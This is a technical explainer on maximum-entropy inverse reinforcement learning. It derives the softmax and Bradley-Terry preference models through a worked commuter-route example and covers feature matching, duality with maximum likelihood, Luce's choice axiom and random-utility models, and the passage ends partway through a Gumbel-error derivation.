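# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the softmax model of human preferences

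## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is it ambiguous?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what someone is trying to achieve, from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Machine-learning researchers took up the inverse problem around 2000. Economists had by then spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

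Maximum-entropy IRL, which dates from 2008, assumes that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With only two options, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which language model developers use to turn human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" into a reward for training.

IRL is useful in practice because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, closeness to the kerb and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they doubted that they could weight each of these reliably. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic is different every time. According to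 Rawat and Rust, the largest published real-world application of IRL fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### A small road network

Suppose a driver commutes from home to work over a bridge. A main road and a back street lead from home to the bridge, and another main road and back street lead from the bridge to work. Each of the four is a mile long.

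Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the driver can be in: at home, at the bridge, or at work. Its *actions* are the choices available in each state, here "main road" and "back street". A *transition probability* is the chance that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. In this network every transition probability is 0 or 1, but if floods turned the driver back from the first back street one day in ten, choosing "back street" at home would lead to the bridge with probability 0.9 and back home with probability 0.1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory*, written τ, is a complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. The driver has four possible trajectories.

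A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, but a two-mile commute doesn't need discounting. *Features* are measured properties of a trajectory, here the miles of main road and back street. Much of the early work assumes that the reward is linear in the features, so that R(τ) = θ · φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists the feature totals and θ their weights. If the reward is −1 for each mile of main road and −2 for each mile of back street, then θ = (−1, −2), and the four trips compare as follows.

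| Trip | Main-road miles | Back-street miles | Return | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, main | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Main, back | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.20 |
| Back, main | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.20 |
| Back, back | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.07 |

Real road networks differ from small examples mainly in size. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. Its 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn.

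The last column of the table comes from the *softmax*, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The exponentials of the four returns are 0.135, 0.050, 0.050 and 0.018. They add up to 0.253, and dividing each by that sum (the *partition function*, Z) gives the probabilities. Adding 10 to every return would leave the column unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

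With two options, the softmax reduces to the *logistic function*, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between the two scores. If roadworks left the driver only "main, main" and "main, back", whose returns differ by 1, the model would give the better trip a probability of σ(1) = 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p log p over the options, with natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if a driver always takes the same trip and log 4 = 1.39 if the driver picks among the four trips with equal probability. For the probabilities in the table, it is 1.16. *Likelihood* is the probability a model gives to the observed data. If the driver goes "main, main" on two days and "main, back" on a third, the likelihood under the table's model is 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.20, or about 0.056. It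 is 0.016 under a model in which all four trips are equally probable, so the table's weights fit the observed trips better.

### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. Stuart Russell stated the problem this way in 1998, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his statement. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the later literature starts from Andrew Ng and Russell's 2000 formulation.

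In a Markov decision process the problem comes down to a set of inequalities. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no action has a higher Q than the one π selects:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

In reinforcement learning, we know the reward and look for a π that satisfies these inequalities. IRL is the reverse problem of finding the reward from a known π.

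If the reward is zero everywhere, every Q is zero, so each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds for any policy π. A zero reward is therefore consistent with the behavior of the careful commuter, the reckless one and the one who drives in circles. One way a problem can be ill-posed is that the data do not determine a unique solution, and inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed in this way.

Ruling out the zero reward by hand does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose the driver takes the main road at both stages every day. This is optimal under any weights that give a mile of main road at least as much reward as a mile of back street, such as (−1, −2) or (−1, −50). Both sets of weights fit the commute equally well, but they predict different routes in a town where the driver must choose between one mile of back street and three miles of main road. The first predicts the back street (a reward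 of −2 against −3), and the second predicts the main road (−3 against −50). This is a serious defect, because a learned reward is usually meant for predicting or planning in new places.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such cases from harmless ones. Doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, so it doesn't matter whether the true weights are (−1, −2) or (−2, −4). Other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the ambiguity persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so it is not caused by a shortage of data.

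### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward. They could do this without identifying that reward.

Let μ(π) be the average feature totals of trajectories produced by policy π (discounted, if rewards are). Because the return is linear in the features, and an average of sums is a sum of averages,

expected return of π = E[θ · φ(τ)] = θ · E[φ(τ)] = θ · μ(π).

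A policy's expected return is the sum of its average features weighted by θ. If the learner's policy has the same average features as the demonstrator, their expected returns are equal for every θ, so the learner does not need to know the true one. If the two vectors of averages are only within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

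Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and compares its average features with the demonstrator's. It then finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end, either a person picks an acceptable policy from the collection or the algorithm mixes the policies by making a weighted random choice of one at the start of each trajectory and following it throughout.

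Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and they bounded the number of demonstrations that suffice. With k features and a permitted failure probability of δ, the bound is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ). This is a worst-case figure, and for two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 175,000 demonstrations. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the list omits something the driver cares about, the learner can do worse than the driver, by at most an amount proportional to the part of the reward that the features fail to capture.

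The weights that turn up along the way carry no such guarantee, and Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Worse, matching does not even settle the behaviour. Suppose the commuter averages one mile of main road and one mile of back street per trip. All of the following policies produce exactly those averages:

- always taking the main road first and the back street second;
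- always doing the reverse;
- tossing a coin each morning between "main, main" and "back, back";
- tossing a separate coin at each stage.

They give different predictions of what the driver will do tomorrow. The probability of "main, main" is zero under the first two, one half under the coin tossed each morning, and one quarter under the separate coins. Ziebart and colleagues raised the general objection that many policies lead to the same feature counts. When the demonstrator is not optimal, only a mixture of policies will match the demonstrator's counts, and many different mixtures do. They proposed choosing the match with the greatest entropy.

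### When the demonstrator is not the best

Another way out of the ambiguity is to demand more of the reward. A reward of zero makes the demonstrator's route optimal only by making it tie with everything else, so one can insist that the route win, and win clearly. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, did this. For each demonstrated trajectory τᵢ they required

θ · φ(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ θ · φ(τ) + Lᵢ(τ) for every alternative τ.

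Here Lᵢ(τ) is a loss that grows with the difference between τ and the demonstration, so the demonstration must beat very different routes by a larger margin. The slack ζᵢ allows the constraint to be violated, at a penalty. Subject to these constraints, the method minimizes the size of the weights together with the penalty on slack. It worked well for planning the routes of outdoor robots. From a satellite image and a single example path that kept to a road, it learned costs that made a planner follow roads in a region it had not seen. When the example path went through trees instead, the learned costs kept the planner under cover.

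Assuming strict optimality causes difficulty when people do not always make the same choice. Suppose the commuter drives "main, main" on eight days out of ten and "back, back" on the other two, out of distraction or for some reason the features leave out. Both trips are optimal only if the weights are equal, and equal weights express no preference for the main road. The assumption therefore ignores the eight-to-two ratio in the data.

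With margins, the demonstrations impose contradictory requirements. Count a loss of 1 for each mile off the demonstrated route, and let d be the main road's weight minus the back street's. The eight main-road days require d to be at least 1, and the two back-street days require it to be at most −1. Both can't hold, so the method needs slack, which allows violations at a penalty. If the penalty is high and proportional to the slack used, it is lowest at d = 1, with all the slack used on the two back-street days. But d = 1 is also the solution for a driver who takes the main road on six days in ten, or on nine. Ratliff and colleagues also allowed a squared penalty, which makes d vary with the proportion of days (0.2 for six in ten and 0.8 for nine, if the preference for small weights is negligible). Even then, the planner picks the single best route and predicts "main, main" every morning.

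Ziebart and colleagues held that it is common for no reward to make the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens when people are imperfect or when the model of their surroundings omits something they respond to. It did limited harm in practice. On withheld trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the predictions of maximum-margin planning shared 75.3% of their distance with the real routes, against 72.4% for a rule that always chose the fastest route. Ratliff and colleagues had set out to imitate behaviour and took no position on whether a true reward lay behind it. But for someone who wants to recover the reward, how often people make worse choices is evidence of how much better the good ones are, and a method that returns only a best route does not use that evidence.

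### Demonstrations and judgements

Everything so far has relied on demonstrations. A driver demonstrating a route chooses it from all the routes they could have taken, and the observer has to work out what that very large set contained. The alternative is to show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (Freire da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) described an early variant of IRL in which an evaluator rates behaviours relative to one another and the learner never sees the desired behaviour.

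Judgements of this kind are attractive because the person need not be able to perform the task, and the questioner chooses what to ask about. If the commuter never goes near the toll bridge, we cannot learn how much they mind tolls from any amount of commuting data, but we can ask whether a trip over the bridge is better or worse than the usual one. Gleave and Toyer make the same point about states that demonstrations never reach, and add that answering such questions takes more mental effort than being watched.

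If a person says that the first of two trips is strictly better, that single answer rules out a reward of zero, which a demonstration cannot do if we assume only that the person acts optimally. The answer does not determine the size of the preference, because θ and 2θ rank every pair of trips the same way. People also sometimes give different answers when they compare the same two trips on different days, and then no reward is consistent with all their answers, just as none was consistent with all ten of the commuter's days. To learn from such lapses in either demonstrations or comparisons, a method needs a rule for how often a person will choose the worse option, given how much worse it is.

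## How does maximising entropy lead to exponentiated rewards?

Ziebart and colleagues derived such a rule from the principle of maximum entropy rather than from a theory of human error. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle in 1957 as a way to choose among probability distributions that satisfy the same known constraints. It selects the one with the greatest entropy. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Claude Shannon's work on information theory in the Princeton library as a graduate student and immediately saw its importance for physics. Jaynes later recast statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference and offered the principle as a general method for many fields.

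The usual argument for the principle is that it assumes nothing beyond the constraints or, as Jaynes later put it, that the result "carefully avoids assuming anything that is not known". Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra illustrate this in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* with a translator who always renders the English word "in" by one of five French phrases. If we know nothing else, a model that always picks "dans" fits the facts, and so does one that splits evenly between two of the phrases, but we have no evidence for either. Giving each phrase a probability of one fifth avoids favouring any phrase without evidence, and it also maximises entropy. When there are further constraints, the principle keeps the probabilities as even as those constraints allow.

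Tossing a separate coin at each stage is the maximum-entropy policy among those that match the commuter's average of one mile on each kind of road. Its entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four trips. Tossing a single coin each morning gives an entropy of 0.69, and always driving the same mixed trip gives 0.

### Three routes and an average

Suppose a driver can reach work by routes of 1, 2 and 3 km, and we know only that the average trip is 1.5 km. If the 3 km route has probability t, the 2 km route must have probability 0.5 − 2t and the 1 km route 0.5 + t. Any t from 0 to 0.25 fits this average. The table shows the two extremes and the value of t with the greatest entropy (in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms).

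| t | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.116 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

To find the middle row, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three probabilities. As t increases, the entropy changes at the rate 2 log p₂ − log p₁ − log p₃. This rate is zero at the peak, so p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. Each extra kilometre therefore multiplies the probability by the same factor, x. For the average to be 1.5 km, x must satisfy 3x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 0.434. Since 0.434 = exp(−0.834), a route of k kilometres has a probability proportional to exp(−0.834k), which is a softmax with a reward of −0.834 per kilometre.

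### The multipliers become reward weights

The general derivation follows the same path with any number of trajectories and features. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so that the probability of a trajectory depends only on what the agent chooses; random environments call for a different kind of entropy. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ and let φ̄ be the demonstrator's average features. The problem is to

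maximise H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) = 1 and Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = φ̄,

where the sums run over all trajectories. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier. Let ν be the multiplier for the total probability and θ the list of multipliers for the features:

Λ = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + ν(Σ p(τ) − 1) + θ · (Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − φ̄).

At the maximum, the derivative of Λ with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

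−log p(τ) − 1 + ν + θ · φ(τ) = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) × exp(ν − 1).

The last factor is the same for every trajectory. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, it has to equal 1/Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · φ(τ)). Hence

p(τ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ).

Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the only maximum. The remaining step is to find the θ for which the features match.

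The derivation did not involve a reward. θ entered as a list of multipliers, and calling them reward weights is an interpretation. θ · φ(τ) does behave as a return should, because trajectories with equal scores are equally probable and the trajectory with the highest score is the most probable. Also, if we hold θ fixed, Λ is the expected value of θ · φ(τ) plus the entropy, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of p. The model therefore describes an agent that values variety in its trajectories as well as return. Gleave and Toyer cautiously call the interpretation "(somewhat) justified", because the equations for the resulting policy resemble those for optimal planning.

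A multiplier also measures how strongly its constraint limits the entropy. In the three-route example, raising the average from 1.5 to 1.6 km would raise the greatest possible entropy by about 0.07, close to the multiplier's estimate of 0.1 × 0.834 ≈ 0.083. At an average of 2 km, all three routes are equally probable and the cost is zero. Above 2 km, the cost is negative, meaning that the modelled driver prefers longer routes. The sign convention varies between papers. In an earlier abstract, Ziebart and colleagues wrote the weights as costs, with exp(−w · φ) in place of exp(θ · φ).

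The formula breaks down for a driver who always takes the 1 km route. The average length is then exactly 1 km, so the other routes must have a probability of zero, which no finite cost per kilometre can produce. Berger and colleagues explain that the maximum-entropy distribution in such cases is the limit of a sequence of softmax models. Maximum entropy therefore gives no finite cost for a demonstrator who always makes the best choice, which is the ideal case for earlier methods.

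Loops in the road network can also make Z infinite. Suppose a driver can go round either of two loops as many times as they like, and each circuit lowers the trip's reward by c. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n circuits, each with a weight of exp(−cn), and the sum over n is finite only if c is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. So Z can be infinite even when every circuit makes the trip worse. According to Ziebart and colleagues, this can't happen at the reward weights that solve the problem, provided the demonstrated trips all end after finitely many steps.

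### A guarantee against the worst case

Another defence of Jaynes's principle concerns forecasting. Suppose a forecaster must assign a probability q(τ) to every trajectory before seeing which one the driver takes, and then suffers a *log loss* of −log q(τ), which is small if the actual trajectory was given a high probability and infinite if it was given none. The forecaster knows only the driver's average features and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof that the best forecast is the maximum-entropy distribution.

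Call that distribution p\*. If the driver's true distribution is p, the expected loss of forecasting p\* is

−Σ p(τ) log p\*(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ · φ̄.

The right-hand side depends on p only through its average features, so every p with the same average features as p\* gives the same expected loss. That loss is the entropy of p\*, because p\* is one of these distributions. In the three-route example, the expected loss is 0.90 whether the driver splits evenly between the two shorter routes or never uses the middle one.

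No other forecast can guarantee an expected log loss this low. The true distribution might be p\* itself, in which case, by the *information inequality*, any other forecast would have a higher expected log loss than p\*. The forecast (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) also averages 1.5 km. Its expected loss would be below 0.90 for a driver who never takes the longest route, but 1.20 for one who takes the shortest route on 75% of trips and the longest on the other 25%.

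The strength of this defence depends on whether log loss is the right measure. Grünwald and Dawid consider it clearly appropriate for data compression and some kinds of gambling, and they show that other losses have their own entropies. The *Brier score*, for example, is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Minimising its worst case for the three routes gives probabilities of 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083, which fall linearly, by 0.25 for each extra kilometre. The exponential therefore comes from the choice of log loss as well as from caution.

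Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Commuters also don't choose their actions to make a forecaster's predictions fail. Still, maximising entropy gives a worst-case guarantee to a forecaster who knows only the averages. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended this guarantee to random environments.

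### The same weights by maximum likelihood

Someone who distrusts both defences can reach the same model by a more conventional route. Assume from the start that trajectories follow a softmax, and look for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With m demonstrations τ₁ to τₘ, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = (1/m) Σ log p_θ(τᵢ) = θ · φ̄ − log Z(θ).

Now take any distribution p that matches the demonstrated features and any weights θ, whether or not p_θ matches them. By the information inequality,

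H(p) ≤ −Σ p(τ) log p_θ(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ · φ̄ = −ℓ(θ).

The entropy of any matching distribution thus never exceeds the negative log-likelihood of any softmax model. If a softmax model also matches the features, its entropy equals its negative log-likelihood, so it has the highest entropy of any matching distribution and the highest likelihood of any softmax model. Maximising entropy over the matching distributions and maximising likelihood over the softmax models are *dual* problems with the same solution.

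Among softmax models with the chosen features, the maximum-entropy solution fits the data best. Berger and colleagues offer this as an added justification for anyone who does not find the entropy argument compelling. The justification is conditional, however, because a model of another form might fit better.

To find the weights, we need the slope of ℓ. Differentiating log Z with respect to the weight on feature k gives

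∂ log Z(θ)/∂θₖ = Σ φₖ(τ) exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ) = E_θ[φₖ(τ)],

the average of that feature under the model. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = φ̄ − E_θ[φ(τ)],

demonstrated features minus expected features. If the demonstrator covers more main road than the model expects, the weight on main road goes up.

In the three-route example, the reward starts at zero per kilometre, and the average length under the model is 2 km. The gradient is therefore 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a step of that size changes the reward to −0.5. The model's average falls to 1.68 km, so the next step is −0.18 and the reward becomes −0.68. The steps shrink as the reward approaches −0.834, where the model's average matches the observed 1.5 km. ℓ is concave, because its matrix of second derivatives is the negative of the features' covariance matrix under the model, so the steps cannot get stuck at a lower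 peak. (Ziebart and colleagues call ℓ convex, which is true of −ℓ.) Calculating the expected features is easy for three routes, but for a whole city it takes up most of the method's computation.

Maximising likelihood also makes sense when the reward is not linear in a list of features, for instance when a neural network computes it. The gradient is then the derivative of the return averaged over the demonstrations, minus the same derivative averaged over the model's trajectories. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument no longer applies in this case, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

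### Starting from a base distribution

Maximising entropy treats equal probabilities as the natural starting point. Often we have a better one, such as the routes that drivers in general take. The principle then becomes: among the distributions that match the features, choose the one closest to a base distribution q₀. Closeness here means a small *relative entropy*, which many papers call the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

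D(p ‖ q₀) = Σ p(τ) log (p(τ)/q₀(τ)).

If q₀ is uniform over N trajectories, D(p ‖ q₀) = log N − H(p), and minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. In general, the Lagrangian derivation goes through as before with log q₀(τ) as an extra term, and it ends with

p(τ) = q₀(τ) exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ q₀(τ) exp(θ · φ(τ)).

The duality survives too. Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, proved that a single distribution p\* minimises the relative entropy and maximises the likelihood, as long as the base gives some probability to everything in the data. Their result includes the limiting cases where no finite weights exist. It rests on an identity like Pythagoras's theorem: for every p that matches the features and every softmax model q built on q₀,

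D(p ‖ q) = D(p ‖ p\*) + D(p\* ‖ q).

If we set q = q₀, the identity shows that p\* is the matching distribution closest to the base. If we instead set p to the observed frequencies, it shows that p\* is the softmax model closest to the data.

The base distribution affects the inferred reward. Suppose that drivers in general take the 2 km route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. For a driver who averages 1.5 km, the distribution closest to this base that matches the average is (0.5625, 0.375, 0.0625). The reward then falls by log 3, or about 1.10, per kilometre, instead of the 0.834 obtained with a uniform base. We now expect more 2 km trips to begin with, so it takes a stronger dislike of distance to explain the same average.

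The same change can happen without anyone explicitly choosing a base. If the network contains two separate 2 km routes, ordinary maximum entropy counts four options, and the driver's cost is again 1.10. A uniform distribution depends on the list of trajectories it covers, so deciding what counts as a separate trajectory in effect chooses a base.

In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters built an IRL method on relative entropy. They designed it for large or continuous state spaces, where demonstrations cover only a small part of the space and computing a near-optimal policy for each candidate reward is rarely feasible.

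### Features and human behaviour

Jaynes's principle turns constraints into a distribution, but it does not supply the constraints. Berger and colleagues state that it does not directly address how to select features. This weakens the claim that the model assumes nothing beyond what we know. Suppose a driver made 20 trips, 15 by the 1 km route, 5 by the 3 km route and none by the 2 km route. The average is 1.5 km, so the maximum-entropy model gives the 2 km route a probability of 0.268. If that were right, the chance of never seeing the 2 km route in 20 trips would be about 0.002. We know how often the driver took each route, but a model with distance as its only feature uses only the average distance.

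Adding features can also make a model overfit. If a feature were added for use of the 2 km route, its weight would fall without limit until the model ruled that route out. Della Pietra and colleagues show that a model with a separate feature for every observed example can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still fail to generalise. They propose adding features one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the fit.

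Requiring the model's average to equal the observed one is a further assumption. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996) argues that there are other ways to turn data into constraints, and that these can give very different probabilities. With few trips, this assumption is hard to defend, since the driver's long-run average could easily be 1.7 km when the sample average is 1.5 km. The log-loss guarantee would then fail, and the expected loss would be 1.07 instead of 0.90.

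A common remedy is to let the averages differ by up to a small tolerance, which amounts to maximising the likelihood with a penalty on the weights' absolute values. With a tolerance of 0.1 km, the absolute value of the weight in the example falls from 0.834 to 0.64 per kilometre. Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting procedure with a similar effect and noted that the bounds on sampling error depend on the number of features only through its logarithm.

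None of this gives a reason why people should behave as the model describes. Della Pietra and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the spellings of English words, and the feature "this character is a lower-case letter" got a weight of about 1.944. This means a string with a lower-case letter in a given position is about seven times as probable as an otherwise identical string without one there. The weight summarises a frequency and is not evidence of a preference for lower-case letters. The driver's weight of 0.834 also only summarises a frequency until we add a claim about how drivers choose.

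In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues list several reasons why behaviour looks random to an observer. The person may know something the observer does not, the observer's information may be noisy, or the person's way of deciding may itself be random. These explanations can produce the same averages, and so the same fitted weights, but what the person will do when circumstances change depends on which one is true.

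Suppose the 1 km route closes. If we keep the penalty of 0.834 per km, the model gives the 2 km route a probability of 0.70 and the 3 km route 0.30. But the entropy argument relied on an average of 1.5 km, which is now impossible because both remaining routes are longer. A driver who had split their trips evenly between the two shorter routes, and who never considers the longest, will now take the 2 km route every day. To predict 0.70, we have to assume that 0.834 describes a lasting preference and that the driver chooses among any set of routes by the same exponential rule.

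## Why the exponential, and in what sense are the choices consistent?

The prediction of 0.70 for the 2 km route came from removing the closed road and rescaling the other two probabilities: 0.268/(0.268 + 0.116) = 0.70. This assumes that closing one road does not change the odds between the other two. The softmax is also consistent in that only differences in reward matter, so a toll on a bridge that every trip crosses does not affect the choice between the main road and the back street.

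The exponential comes from requiring both that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available and that only differences in reward matter. Neither property implies the other. If a driver picks each route with probability proportional to its reward, with all rewards positive, the odds between routes with rewards of 2 and 1 are 2 to 1 regardless of the other routes, but adding 10 to both rewards changes the odds to 12 to 11. In some other models, only differences in reward matter, but the odds between two options shift when a third appears.

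### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated the condition on menus in 1959. Let T be the full choice set, S a smaller set drawn from it, and p_S(i) the probability of choosing option i from S. Luce's choice axiom is

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ p_T(k), where the sum runs over the options k in S.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount Luce's reasoning in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. People often narrow their options in stages, first to a subset and then to a single choice. Luce argued that in a simple decision, the final probabilities should not depend on which subset the person chose first. He accepted that they probably do in complex decisions, and choosing a route across a city is arguably complex.

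If every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom gives each one a positive weight. Take any positive constant c and set wᵢ = c × p_T(i). Substituting into the axiom, c cancels, and

p_S(i) = wᵢ / Σ w_k for every menu S.

These weights are unique up to scale. If another set of weights w′ also works, then on the full menu p_T(i) = w′ᵢ / Σ w′_k, so each w′ᵢ is p_T(i) times the same constant, Σ w′_k. For the three routes, the weights could be 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, or about 5.3, 2.3 and 1.

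This proof doesn't use reward. A driver whose weights equal the rewards themselves, or their squares, also satisfies Luce's axiom. We can always call the logarithm of an option's weight its reward, but then the exponential formula is true by definition. The formula becomes a claim about behaviour only when we know something else about the reward, for instance that it is a sum over the miles of a trip.

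Economists call much the same condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that has caused some confusion. The softmax model satisfies it exactly on the definition above, although Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the model violates it. The economist Gérard Debreu, whom they cite, objected instead that satisfying the condition leads to strange predictions when two options are near-duplicates.

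### Odds that multiply

The statistician I. J. Good derived the two-option version in 1955 from a condition on odds. If a driver prefers route A to route B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, the condition requires the odds for A over C to be the product, 6 to 1. In probabilities, 0.75 and 0.67 for the first two comparisons imply 0.86 for the third.

Equivalently, people may give circular answers under this model, but they are equally likely to do so in either direction. Suppose the driver compares each pair once. The chance of answering that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14. The chance of answering that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C is 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7, which is also 1/14.

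We can derive weights from Good's condition by choosing any option as a reference and letting wᵢ be the odds of i over it. Under the condition, the odds of i over the reference equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over the reference, so the odds of i over j are wᵢ/wⱼ. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards log wᵢ.

Good reasoned that if B is more likely to beat C than to beat D, we would expect the same of A, and multiplying odds is perhaps the simplest rule that ensures this. Hamilton and colleagues report another argument, by Jech, who considered two teams that never meet but have both played a third. The first team counts as better if it beats the third and the third beats the second. The second counts as better if both results go the other way, and any other combination is inconclusive. The odds then multiply as Good required. Jech held that this was the only correct way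 to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues consider "a little bold".

### Adding the same reward to every option

Now suppose that an option's weight depends only on its reward, through some function f. The second kind of consistency requires

f(a + c)/f(b + c) = f(a)/f(b) for all rewards a and b and every shift c.

Set b = 0 and write g(x) = f(x)/f(0). The condition becomes

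g(a + c) = g(a) g(c).

It follows that g(2) = g(1)², g(3) = g(1)³ and so on. Since g(½) × g(½) = g(1), g(½) must be the square root of g(1), and the same reasoning gives g(x) = g(1)ˣ for every fraction x. If f is increasing, g cannot jump about between the fractions, so the formula holds for every x. Writing β for log g(1), we have

f(x) = f(0) exp(βx), with β > 0.

The factor f(0) is the same for every option, so it cancels. Luce's axiom and shift invariance together therefore leave only the softmax, with one free parameter, the rationality coefficient β.

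The exponential form matters when rewards add up over time. Suppose a driver weights each route by the inverse of its length, which Luce's axiom allows. After 2 km, the driver reaches a junction and can finish by a road of 1 km or one of 2 km. Comparing whole trips, 3 km against 4 km, gives odds of 4 to 3 in favor of the shorter road, while comparing only the remaining distances gives 2 to 1, so the prediction depends on where we start counting. With an exponential rule, the first 2 km multiply both weights by the same factor, so the odds are the same whether we count from home or from the junction.

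The exponential also turns sums into products, so the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its steps. In the commuter's network, the probability of choosing the main road is 0.73 at home and 0.73 again at the bridge, so the probability of "main, main" is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. A softmax over whole trips is therefore also a softmax at each stage, although chance events in the environment complicate this.

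Shift invariance is a questionable assumption about people. A five-minute difference may matter a great deal between trips of 10 and 15 minutes but very little between trips of 120 and 125 minutes. If the odds depend on the ratio of the times, we can restore the exponential formula by making the reward proportional to minus the logarithm of the trip's duration. But the logarithm of a total is not the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so the trip's reward is no longer the sum of the rewards for its parts. A model in which every minute reduces the reward by the same amount therefore cannot describe a driver who chooses this way.

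### Noise in the comparison

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a mechanism to explain why people's choices would be random. Each option has a true value, the person's impression of it is that value plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the best impression. This is a *random-utility model*. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution, the bell curve, but remarked that other shapes might fit better.

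Errors produce the softmax when they follow the *Gumbel*, or double exponential, distribution, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)). To see why, let Xᵢ be independent Gumbel errors and let vᵢ = exp(Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is the reward of option i.

1. Define Yᵢ = exp(−Xᵢ). The probability that Yᵢ exceeds y is exp(−y), so Yᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average.
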